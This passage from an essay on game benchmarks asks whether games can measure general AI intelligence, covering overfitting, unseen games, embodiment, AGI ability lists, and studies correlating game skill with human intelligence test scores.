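An agent that scores well with AI partners may not do so with human ones. In Hanabi, the best learning agents by 2020 scored about 24 of 25 when two copies from the same training run played together, but the average fell to about 2.5 when researchers paired agents from separate runs of the same method. Each pair had invented its own code during training, so a red hint might mean "play your newest card" to one agent and "throw it away" to another.

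The researchers then changed the training so that the partners saw the colors shuffled differently, which made codes tied to a particular color useless. With this and one further change, agents from separate training runs scored about 22 points together. With human partners they averaged nearly 16, compared with about 9 for agents trained by the older method. A test with AI partners alone would still have overstated how well the agents work with people.

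Language models might have less trouble, since they learned their habits from human writing and can ask a partner what a hint means, but the evidence so far is mixed. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* uses a word game in which a player gives clues that a teammate should understand and an eavesdropper shouldn't. The paper includes games between people and AI, and reports that the language models it tested did worse than humans and even worse than simple programs that compare word meanings.

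Game Arena's rankings have the same limitation. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that every model plays every other model many times, which makes the order statistically reliable. But a model might lead the Werewolf ranking through skills that would help little against a suspicious person, such as exploiting other models' tendency to accept almost any polite claim, or recognising how models write when they lie.

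Testing with people removes this doubt, but it also eliminates most of the savings that make games attractive. Cicero played 40 games, each against six human opponents, over a total of about 72 hours. That is as much as 430 hours of human play, which would cost about $13,000 for a single system at the $30 an hour that Epoch AI paid its board game players.

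## Why must a test use many games the system has not seen?

Togelius's last premise is that a test must use many games, preferably ones that the system's developers have not seen. A high score in a single familiar game may show only that the system is tailored to that game. Developers can tailor a system by hand, as the car-racing entrants did when they wrote steering rules for one contest. Training can also tailor it unintentionally, by teaching an agent habits that stop working as soon as the game changes.

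### What an agent learns from one game

A system overfits when it does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new examples of the same kind. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must reach a coin at the far end of each level. Software can generate an unlimited number of levels. The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level every time. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, then tested it on levels it had never seen.

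An attempt lasts about 100 steps, so each agent made roughly 2.5 million attempts. The agent trained on 100 levels played each of them more than 25,000 times. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000 levels. The ninth agent did best on new levels.

This was a mild test because the controls, rules and goal stayed the same. Luo and colleagues explain that Procgen, a later set of 16 generated games, also separates memorising levels from learning to play. In some of these games, agents had to train on up to 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as old ones.

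Overfitting happens because training rewards any method that scores well. In Breakout, the paddle is always at the same height. A network could learn to move the paddle under the ball, or learn which button to press for each exact pattern of pixels. Both methods earn the same score, so training does not favor the more general one. In a 2017 paper, *Schema Networks*, researchers at the company Vicarious trained an agent on Breakout. When they raised the paddle slightly, the agent played far worse. NYU Tandon reports that even shifting colors or positions on the screen can make a trained agent ineffective.

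### How many games are enough?

Using more games also makes the average score more reliable. Suppose a system's ability varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, and its results in repeated plays of one game vary by 20. If it plays G games R times each, the typical error in its average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{G} + \frac{20^2}{G R}}$$

The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 plays.

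| Games | Plays of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.1 points |

Playing one game 1,000 times gives a very accurate score for that game but almost no information about the others. Estimating general ability from a set of games assumes that the researcher picked them at random from the range that matters, so a hundred similar platform games would be little better than one.

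### Which games should count most?

Legg and Hutter's measure favors simple environments, halving the weight for each extra bit of description. Schaul and colleagues turned this into something a researcher could run. They replaced the set of all environments with games written in a game description language, such as the one used for General Game Playing. They also replaced the uncomputable length of the shortest program with

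$$K = l + \log_2 \tau$$

where l is the length of the game's actual description in bits and τ is the time a computer needs to run one episode. A game that takes twice as long to run therefore counts half as much. A built-in opponent is part of the description, so chess against Deep Blue would count for less than chess against a simple program.

Three invented games show what the weights do. The complexities are far too small for real games, but only the differences between them matter.

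| Game | Complexity | Relative weight | Counter specialist | Platform specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking counters from a pile | 10 bits | 4 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Small maze | 11 bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Platform game | 12 bits | 1 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | | 57 | 14 | 60 |

The generalist rightly comes first, but the counter specialist is a close second, although it can play only the easiest game. Schaul and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that complex games far outnumber simple ones. Eight platform games of 12 bits each, for example, would together count twice as much as the counter game. They also argue that a general agent should be able to handle simple tasks, and compare one that can't to a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

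In practice, a researcher would draw games at random in proportion to their weights, picking the counter game four times as often as the platform game, and take a plain average of the scores. The researcher can stop the test at any time, but the result becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

One objection to randomly generated games is that most would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that this wouldn't affect the ranking much, because every agent fails the impossible games and every reasonable agent solves the trivial ones. They are right, but the pointless games would make the test much less efficient. If nine games in ten are impossible, two agents that average 60 and 50 on the rest average only 6 and 5 overall, and the researcher needs about ten times as many games to tell them apart.

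They also considered scoring how much an agent improves between its early and late attempts. An agent could raise that score by playing badly on purpose at first, so they let each agent choose when to stop practising and score only its play after that.

### Buying skill with practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later designed ARC-AGI-3, argued against measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from that experience.

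OpenAI Five, for example, had 45,000 years of practice at Dota 2, or nearly 400 million hours. That is about 20,000 times as much as a professional with 20,000 hours of practice. Neither a match result nor Legg and Hutter's formula accounts for this difference. The time limit that Schaul and colleagues set covers practice during the test but not training before it.

Unseen games solve part of this problem, because a developer can't train a system on a game that doesn't exist yet. But the developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. A good score on a new game is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence when the game differs more from those the system trained on.

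### What people already know

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. Most people can guess that ladders are for climbing and fire is dangerous. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game with ladders, enemies and a princess to reach, and gave players no instructions. The researchers then redrew the objects to look unfamiliar, without changing how the game worked.

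People took about twice as long to finish the redrawn game, while a reinforcement learning agent took about the same time on both versions because it started with no information about what a ladder was. The researchers removed more clues in other versions, such as which parts of the picture were objects and whether things that looked alike behaved alike. In the most extreme version, people's average time rose from about two minutes to over twenty.

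Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that a curiosity-driven learning agent may need four million key presses, or 37 hours, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. The 37 hours appear to come from a small platform game that people finish in a couple of minutes. If so, the agent was hundreds of times slower than people at that game, and the comparison with ten hours makes the gap look much smaller than it was.

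But the study by Dubey and colleagues also weakens the case for treating human speed as a pure measure of learning ability. Much of that speed comes from years of experience with objects, gravity and other games. Commercial games reward this experience because their designers assume players have it. A game full of ladders and locked doors therefore tests how well a player uses human knowledge as well as how fast it learns. ARC-AGI-3 reduces the human advantage by relying only on very basic knowledge.

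### Where unseen games come from

In 2015, Lehman and Miikkulainen's *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* proposed general video game playing as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. The paper objected that a program can do well in such a conversation by faking intelligence. It called for a test that is easy to automate and that only a powerful, general AI could pass.

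In the General Video Game AI Competition, designers write each game as a short text file that lists the objects, how they behave, what happens when they touch and how the game ends. For example, one line might specify that a player who touches gold removes it and gains a point. New games are therefore easy to write, and the organisers could keep ten of them secret for the final test. Entrants had 40 milliseconds per move. The framework provided a simulator of each game, so programs did not have to discover the rules by trial and error. The winner of the first competition, in 2014, ran a form of tree search on this simulator and won about half of its test games.

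*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, adapted the framework for language models. The researchers first tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on all 118 games, each with up to five levels. The model played each level twice and failed most of them, including many that people would find simple. The researchers then tried nine models on six of the games. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius says that all of the models performed terribly.

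That verdict applies to models now several generations old. The benchmark has also lost part of its original purpose. The entrants of 2014 had not seen the competition's games, but many of those games have now been public for years, so a language model trained on the web may have seen them.

Software can generate new games or new levels. Cobbe and colleagues generated levels, Verma and colleagues used a model to invent whole board games, and Ying and colleagues used one to rebuild popular video games. These approaches change different things, so a good score on each supports a different conclusion. Luo and colleagues distinguish between new maps, new modes of the same game and entirely new games, and warn that success in a new game may come from familiar skills such as navigation.

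| What is new | What stays the same | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The level or map | Rules, controls and goal | The system did not just memorise the levels |
| The mode | The game's basic design | It can cope with different opponents, rewards or rules |
| The whole game | Perhaps the genre and controls | Its skills carry over to a related game |
| The genre and the rules | Only basic facts, such as that objects persist | It can work out an unfamiliar world |

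*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that AI has beaten many games without coming near general intelligence. It proposes an even harder test, in which a game's rules change without warning while the agent is playing. An agent that has learned the rules must then notice that they no longer apply.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

A language model's training data may include information about a game the model has never played. Popular games have walkthroughs, wikis and forum discussions that explain where to find keys and how to solve puzzles. When a model has been trained on such material, researchers call the test contaminated. The model's score then partly reflects recall, and a test meant to measure exploration may instead measure how well the model follows directions.

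In TextQuests, hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, which gives some idea of how much a model could gain from having read about a game during training. The effect of this contamination is probably smaller, because a model won't remember all of a walkthrough it has only read in training. It is also hard to measure, because companies rarely publish their training data.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing games released after the model's training data was collected. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) picked the Viking survival game ASKA partly because it had been available only since June 2024. The team picked Minecraft, by contrast, to test whether an agent could use what its underlying model had learned from text about the game.

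A private game stays unseen only for a while, because whenever researchers test a commercial model on it, they send the company its screens and rules. ARC Prize therefore keeps a separate hidden set for its offline competition. The safest unseen game is one that researchers use once and then retire, but then they cannot compare next year's models on the same game.

### Players trained on many games

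If training on one game produces narrow agents, training one network on many games might produce a general agent. Several companies have trained networks this way and tested them on games they had left out of the training.

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model trained mostly on recordings of people playing. It sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and was trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. In Minecraft, it had to follow short instructions, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. It succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor succeeded at only two. It attempted each kind from 15 different starting situations, so the count doesn't measure how often it succeeded.

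The SIMA Team also recruited video game players who had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players completed about 19% of a sample of tasks in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team concludes that the agent's initial ability in a new game is approaching a person's. However, the players stopped being beginners after two or three tasks, and the comparison leaves out what they learned after that. They failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

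A different experiment with SIMA 2 comes closer to learning a new game. One copy of Gemini graded the agent from 0 to 100 on its attempts at a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, and the agent trained on the graded attempts. After several rounds, it scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task. On some tasks, it did better than the human recordings used for comparison. It did this without human demonstrations of ASKA.

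ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes another agent that uses only a keyboard and mouse, trained on more than 20,000 hours of play along with other data. It reports that the agent did nearly as well as first-time human players in 3D web games it had not seen, and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in tests based on the shooter Doom.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what carries over to a new game. The researchers collected 40,000 hours of online videos, covering more than 1,000 games, in which players show their controller on the screen. Software read the button presses from the picture, and a network learned which buttons people press in which situations. The researchers then repeated the training without one game, trained the network further on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with an identical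 network trained only on that data.

When the network practised on 30 hours of data from a three-dimensional role-playing game, the earlier training improved its success rate by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% in tasks that depended on mechanics specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%. Because the network practised on the left-out game before the test, the experiment measures how much other games help an agent learn a new one, not how well it plays a game it hasn't seen.

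Other studies in the survey by Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern. One compared 120 combinations of training data and model size and found that training on more varied games helped in related games but did little for very different ones. Skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of particular worlds. In another study, a small model that had learned from two or three browser games completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts at one new game and 24 of 30 at a second. The best alternatives completed it 19 and 12 times. On another, longer task, every method failed all 30 times, though the researchers had set its goal beyond the number of steps they allowed.

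Agents trained on many games become more general, but mainly in the skills that games share, such as moving, aiming and fighting. They still mostly have to learn unfamiliar mechanics from scratch.

### The top-100 test

In their 2026 paper, Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle propose a much harder test. According to Popular Science, a system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person needs. For a skilled player, that is perhaps tens of hours per game, according to NYU Tandon. They write that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this challenge and "not even seriously attempting" it.

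The paper explains why each of the main methods struggles with new games. Reinforcement learning needs far too much practice and overfits. Tree search needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't have. Language models are trained mostly on text, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software built for those games. The paper says that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure".

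That last claim was reasonable in early 2026 but is now wrong as a general statement. Since then, models have mastered ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, and they now improve at Earthborne Rangers almost as much as people do. GPT-6 Astra has written winning programs for an unpublished dungeon game.

None of these, though, is a commercial video game running at normal speed, where the paper's claim holds up much better. Astra fails at most of the small games in Gym-Anything-RT when they run at normal speed. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four game benchmarks fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games no longer paused for it. In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of its work on games, still described what a "truly general gaming agent" would make possible, not one the company already had. AI systems have finished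 Pokémon and Minecraft, but these are among the most thoroughly documented games.

Nobody seems to have run the proposed test, and cost is one likely reason. At 30 hours per game, the test takes 3,000 hours of play. A model that makes one decision per second would make 10.8 million calls, which would cost $216,000 at an assumed two cents each. A human baseline with ten players per game, each paid $30 an hour, would cost $900,000.

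The test also needs clearer rules. Many popular games have no ending, and others require human opponents. In an open-world game such as Red Dead Redemption, a player can finish missions, but it isn't obvious what counts as winning the whole game. The condition that the system has not trained on the games is even harder to meet, because games in the top 100 are the kind people write about online. Testing models on games released within the past week would better fit the proposal's purpose.

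### Is programming just another game?

Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle argue that AI systems can write excellent software without being generally intelligent. They describe programming as an unusually well-behaved game, and their argument rests partly on how much code the models have trained on. On this account, skill at programming is like AlphaZero's skill at chess, an impressive result of heavy practice in one domain.

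The comparison is fair about how models learned to program, and it fits Chollet's point that training data can produce skill. It is less convincing about how narrow the resulting skill is. AlphaZero's chess network could only play chess, whereas a model that can program can write a player for a game it has just encountered, as Astra did with the dungeon game. Astra's programs could read that game's state directly, but most commercial games provide only moving images. Astra failed at most of the games in Gym-Anything-RT when it wrote code to play them from the screen at normal speed.

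## Which abilities do game benchmarks leave out?

Togelius conceded in 2016 that video games might not test abilities closely tied to bodily movement. Some roboticists consider this a far more serious omission than he did, because they think intelligence develops from having a body. Current game benchmarks also leave out abilities that don't need a body, such as hearing, writing and factual knowledge. And all games have features that life lacks, such as a designer who made sure the player could win.

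### The case for the body

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised the usual method of the time, in which a program reasoned about symbols that a person had chosen for it. In a classic exercise, a program had to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas, given a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what. A program could not use that description to decide whether the bananas were rotten. The person who wrote it had already decided what mattered, which is part of the problem an intelligent system has to solve.

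Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, under which an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical actions. Such a system needs little internal description of the world, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans. The part that located a can steered the robot towards it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, Herbert could also take a can from a person's hand without extra programming.

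Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, the first vertebrates appeared 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded from these dates that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had observed in the 1980s that computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. If Brooks and Moravec are right, chess and many video games test the part of intelligence that is easier for computers.

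The time evolution took is weak evidence of difficulty, though. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and progress sped up once they existed, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. He accepted that his physical grounding hypothesis was empirical, and language models now provide better evidence. They write software and prove theorems without sensors or motors, so physical grounding can't be necessary for every kind of intelligence. Moravec's observation has held up better, since language models could write working software well before they could reliably tell which way the ball was moving in Breakout.

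*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. It suggests using operating systems and databases instead, because they are cheap to experiment with and avoid physical problems that it considers difficult but peripheral. Brooks would have disagreed that these problems are peripheral. A working database has an advantage over a game because people depend on its contents.

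### What a keyboard removes

Video games played with a keyboard or controller don't test touch, force or balance, and they test almost no fine control of the fingers. To pick up a cup in a game, the player presses a key and the game shows a hand closing around it. In a kitchen, a person has to feel how heavy the cup is, tighten their grip if it slips but not enough to crush it, and keep their balance while leaning over the counter. In the software versions of games that AI systems usually play, the controls also respond at once and never wear out.

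In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) restore some of these difficulties by using a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick. The robot was built by their employer, Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. A camera watches a small screen, a computer chooses one of the 18 joystick actions, and three motors move the stick and press the button. The system costs less than $1,000.

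Making the robots reliable took several rounds of repairs. Screws worked loose, plastic gears wore out, and in one robot a plastic connector broke. Then the joystick wore out because the motors were jerking it, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. Gentler settings fixed this but made the current surge whenever a motor got stuck, and someone then had to restart it by hand. The researchers added a reflex that releases a motor for a millisecond when the current gets too high. After that, the robots completed about 145 hours of learning experiments without human help.

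The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a picture, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. In Assault, where a projectile can arrive 0.2 seconds after it appears, that would leave 35 milliseconds for the choice. The usual software version of the game would wait until the agent had chosen. The agent learned all six games the researchers tried, in runs of five and a half hours. At 6,000 frames per second, software could run the same amount of play in just over three minutes.

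The trained agents did worse on all six games when the researchers moved them to a second, identically built robot. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In two of the games, the researchers let agents continue learning on the new robot, and the agents improved. An ordinary Atari benchmark can't test this kind of adaptation, because every copy of the software behaves identically.

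Physical Atari still leaves out most of what a body does. The joystick sits in a fixed frame, the researchers set the motor positions for each action by hand, and the robot never has to grip anything. Markers on the screen show the agent where the picture is and when it has earned a reward. Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* quotes a harder test, which is to ask a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. The test is meant as a reality check for anyone who expects human-level robots soon.

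### Does the body count as intelligence?

Researchers trying to define general intelligence for machines disagree about how much these physical abilities matter. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities. They did so because they want to measure the mind, whatever the quality of its motors and sensors.

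*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives the body half the weight:

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average cognitive score} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A system that has no body but gets full marks in every cognitive domain scores 0.5 on this measure, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 100%.

The ordinary meaning of "intelligence" supports Hendrycks and colleagues, since nobody thinks a person becomes less intelligent by being paralysed. But that person had already spent years learning how objects feel and move. It is also odd for a measure of general ability to ignore cooking, nursing and repair work. A score that leaves out physical skills is informative as long as nobody uses it to predict how well a system would do such work.

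### Games against two lists of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's list of ten mental faculties, which adds attention and metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking). It also includes control of a body or robot, but leaves touch and smell for later versions.

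The next table combines the two lists. The ratings are judgments about the best-known game benchmarks, and lesser-known benchmarks may cover some of the gaps.

| Ability | Coverage | What game benchmarks test or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Well covered | Objects, positions and motion |
| Planning and discovering rules | Well covered | Central to ARC-AGI-3 |
| Short-term memory | Well covered | Recent events and partly seen maps |
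| Using a computer's controls | Well covered | Keys, buttons and sometimes a mouse |
| Speed | Well covered in live games | Many benchmarks pause |
| Long-term memory | Thinly covered | A few long games, such as Pokémon |
| Attention | Thinly covered | Often needed, rarely measured separately |
| Reading | Thinly covered | Mostly text adventures |
| Reasoning about other players | Thinly covered | Mostly table games and a few team games |
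| Factual knowledge | Thinly covered | Facts about game worlds, little history or science |
| Mathematics | Thinly covered | Counting and arithmetic, hardly any algebra |
| Writing | Thinly covered | Short messages to other players |
| Metacognition | Almost absent | Benchmarks rarely ask how sure a player is |
| Understanding emotions | Almost absent | Feelings rarely affect the score |
| Hearing and speech | Absent | Models usually get pictures and text |
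| Touch, force and balance | Absent | No body |

Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and hearing make up 40 of the 100 points in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a system could do very well on game benchmarks without showing much about its ability in these areas. This hardly matters for the first three, because written exams test them easily and language models already do well on them. GPT-5, a model from 2025, earned 29 of its 57 points on these three. It scored zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories, which a long game requires and a short exam doesn't. Using both exams and games therefore gives a much fuller picture than using either alone.

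Some of the gaps are deliberate, because a good test of learning has to require little prior knowledge. If a game required knowledge of medieval history, a low score could mean either that the player didn't know the history or that it was slow to learn. ARC-AGI-3 excludes letters and numbers, and Ying and colleagues filtered out games such as poker that need extensive specialist knowledge.

Game benchmarks have no such justification for leaving out sound. The models in AI GameStore, for example, received screenshots and text but no sound. Commercial games are full of it, and in many shooting games a player can hear an enemy's footsteps before seeing the enemy. Burnell and colleagues list several skills that such a game could test, including locating a sound and separating simultaneous sounds.

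Emotional understanding is harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues put empathy under common sense, the recognition of facial expressions under vision, and reasoning about other minds under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat social perception, which covers faces, tone of voice and body language, as a separate skill. A text game of Werewolf has none of these cues. A role-playing game may show a character crying, but the player can usually skip the scene and score just as well.

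Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition across AI benchmarks in general. Games could easily help with metacognition. Before each level, the agent would state the probability p that it will finish, and the benchmark would record

$$(p - o)^2$$

where o is 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average is better. An agent that always says 90% but finishes only half the levels averages 0.41, while an equally skilled agent that says 50% averages 0.25. The ordinary game score would be the same for both.

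Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate one ability, so that a low score shows which ability is weak. Most games require several abilities at once, so they are better suited to testing the two composite faculties on the list, problem solving and social cognition, than the other eight.

### What comes from being a game

A benchmark that covered every ability in the table would still have gaps. One is that its designers decide what counts as success. Every game in AI GameStore must have a score that rises as the player makes progress. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, but there is still one to find. Minecraft lets players choose their own goals, so benchmarks add a target, such as killing the dragon. People often have to decide for themselves what is worth doing, and a benchmark with a fixed target can't test whether a system would choose sensibly.

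Designers also make sure that a game can be won. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, states that people can solve all its games. This gives the player useful information. Suppose a player finds a locked door and has searched a share s of the places where a key might be, all equally likely. If the chance that there was a key at all started at p, it is now

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Few games reward knowing when to give up, an ability that matters a great deal in research and business. Suppose a player finds a locked door and starts looking for the key. Designers rarely include a locked door without a way to open it, so the player might begin 95% sure that there is a key, and should still be about 90% sure after searching half the places it could be. In an abandoned building, the chance might start at 20%. After the same search it would drop to 11%, and it would probably be time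 to leave. A benchmark could test this ability by including impossible levels and giving credit for stopping early.

Failure in game benchmarks also has few lasting consequences. The design rules for AI GameStore call for enough lives to let players learn from their mistakes, and a model can choose to restart a level at any time. The four agents that beat Minecraft died 605 times. With unlimited restarts, a player that succeeds in one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That success rate is good enough for a jump in Super Mario Bros. but useless for surgery. ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score for wasted actions, and death in NetHack ends the run, but in both cases the next test starts fresh and nobody outside the game is harmed.

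A system that explores boldly in games, where mistakes do no real damage, may be reckless elsewhere or may be careful when mistakes matter, and its game score doesn't show which. The software environments in *Intelligence without Robots* are more realistic than most games in this respect, because an agent that deletes the wrong records from a working database causes real damage. To avoid that damage, researchers would want to test on a copy of the database, which again removes the consequences.

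### When the rules change

The remaining difference is that a game has fixed rules. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as a dice roll, and practice can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the player's lack of knowledge, which shrinks with practice. Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, concerns events whose probability nobody can sensibly estimate, often because nobody has thought of them.

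The paper argues that game research has dealt almost entirely with the first two. It proposes games in which the available actions, their effects, the rewards and what the player observes can change abruptly at any point. In one example, the rook in chess starts moving like a bishop. In another, an agent playing backgammon has to switch to checkers, which it has never seen, using the remaining pieces.

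A simple calculation shows why this would be hard for a program that relies on past frequencies. Suppose it has seen the rook move in straight lines 1,000 times, and the rook then makes k diagonal moves. A standard estimate of the chance that the next move is diagonal is

$$\frac{k+1}{k+1002}$$

This reaches 50% only after 1,000 diagonal moves. A person would suspect a new rule after one or two. A program that expects occasional rule changes could adapt just as quickly, but only because its designer had foreseen that rules might change.

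The paper's definition has a weakness. The software for a changing game has to contain every rule it can switch to, so one can describe the game as a fixed one with a hidden variable, the rule currently in force. The changes surprise only players and developers who don't know the list of rules. The surprise would also wear off once developers trained their systems on such changes, so the organisers would need new kinds of surprise for every test.

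The paper's proposed practical test is milder than its examples. An agent first trains on a game such as chess, then plays variants of it with random starting positions or new pieces. In the harder stage, it plays a different game, such as poker, after seeing only five to ten demonstrations and without a simulator. For Super Mario Bros., the easier stage uses new levels and the harder one uses Pac-Man. The agent knows that it has started a new game. Current language models have been trained on text about chess, poker and Pac-Man, so even the harder stage would involve no rules unknown to them.

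The paper dates from 2024, and models have since learned to work out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3. But its games usually introduce new elements with a new level, and old elements generally keep working, so they rarely test whether a model would notice that a familiar rule had stopped applying in the middle of a level. Investigating this would take little effort. The paper also cites slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars as evidence that the real world changes in ways that statistics can't capture. That evidence is weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

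### Could other games fill the gaps?

Defenders of games can reply that most of these gaps belong to current benchmarks and not to games as such. Ying and colleagues, for example, plan to add longer games with richer stories and more demanding social reasoning. Existing games could already test much of what is missing:

| Gap | A game that could test it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading faces | L.A. Noire, in which a detective judges whether witnesses are lying | Walkthroughs give the answers |
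| Science | Kerbal Space Program, about building and flying rockets | Long games, extensive online guides |
| Choosing goals | The Sims, a simulation of everyday life | No agreed score |
| Lasting losses | EVE Online, in which destroyed ships are gone for good | Needs thousands of other players |
| Changing rules | Nomic, a table game in which players vote to change the rules | Needs people or a capable AI to play and judge |
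| Touch, force and balance | None on an ordinary screen | Needs a robot |

Games could fill most of these gaps, but doing so would lose much of the time and money that testing with games saves. Testing an AI on a 40-hour story game takes far longer than testing it on a two-minute arcade game. A game without a score also needs a judge. Human judges are expensive, and AI judges make mistakes.

Ying and colleagues argue that human games cover the skills people need in life, but they use "game" broadly enough to include the Olympic Games. Sports test physical abilities such as balance and force, which video games don't. A machine competing in the high jump would need the kind of hardware that Togelius turned to games to avoid.

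## Do game scores predict ability outside games?

A test can be useful without covering every ability. A vocabulary test includes no essays or experiments, yet it predicts school grades fairly well because children who know many words tend to do well at other schoolwork too. The gaps in game benchmarks would matter much less if game scores predicted the missing abilities in the same way. Psychologists treat this as a question of validity, or whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. A valid test of general intelligence should predict performance on tasks outside the test.

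### People who are good at games

The highest correlation comes from *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence* (Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues, 2015). As The Daily Dot reported, 188 college students played 12 video games in a laboratory and took 11 intelligence tests. General skill at the games correlated with general performance on the tests at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This is not very surprising, because the games were "brain games", which closely resemble intelligence tests.

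Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues then tried ordinary games. For *Intelligence and video games* (2019), they had 134 students play ten games from five genres, including the shooter Splatoon, the puzzle game Hook and a version of Space Invaders. Few of the students played often, and over 90% didn't know the games. The students also took six tests of reasoning, spatial ability and mental speed. This time the correlation between game and test performance was 0.79.

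That figure doesn't apply to any single game. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what the ten games have in common, did the same for the six tests, and correlated the two estimates. This removes luck and any knack that helps in only one game. If a game correlates at 0.6 with what the games share, and a test correlates at 0.6 with what the tests share, the game and the test correlate at only

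$$0.6 \times 0.79 \times 0.6 \approx 0.28$$

In the study, the correlations between scores on individual games and the best reasoning test ranged from 0.19 to 0.60. The choice of games probably raised these correlations, since the researchers left out any that relied heavily on memory, vocabulary or hand control. They were surprised that two games that seem to depend on fast reactions were unrelated to the tests of mental speed but weakly related to reasoning.

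Long games and competitive games give similar but weaker results. *The Measurement of Intelligence in the XXI Century using Video Games* reports that among 47 people who played the puzzle adventure *Professor Layton and the Curious Village* for up to 15 hours, the more intelligent ones finished sooner. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017) studied League of Legends, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They gave 56 experienced players a test in which they completed visual patterns. Scores correlated with the players' ranks at 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.60), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. A test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes showed no relationship with rank, even though this is a team game.

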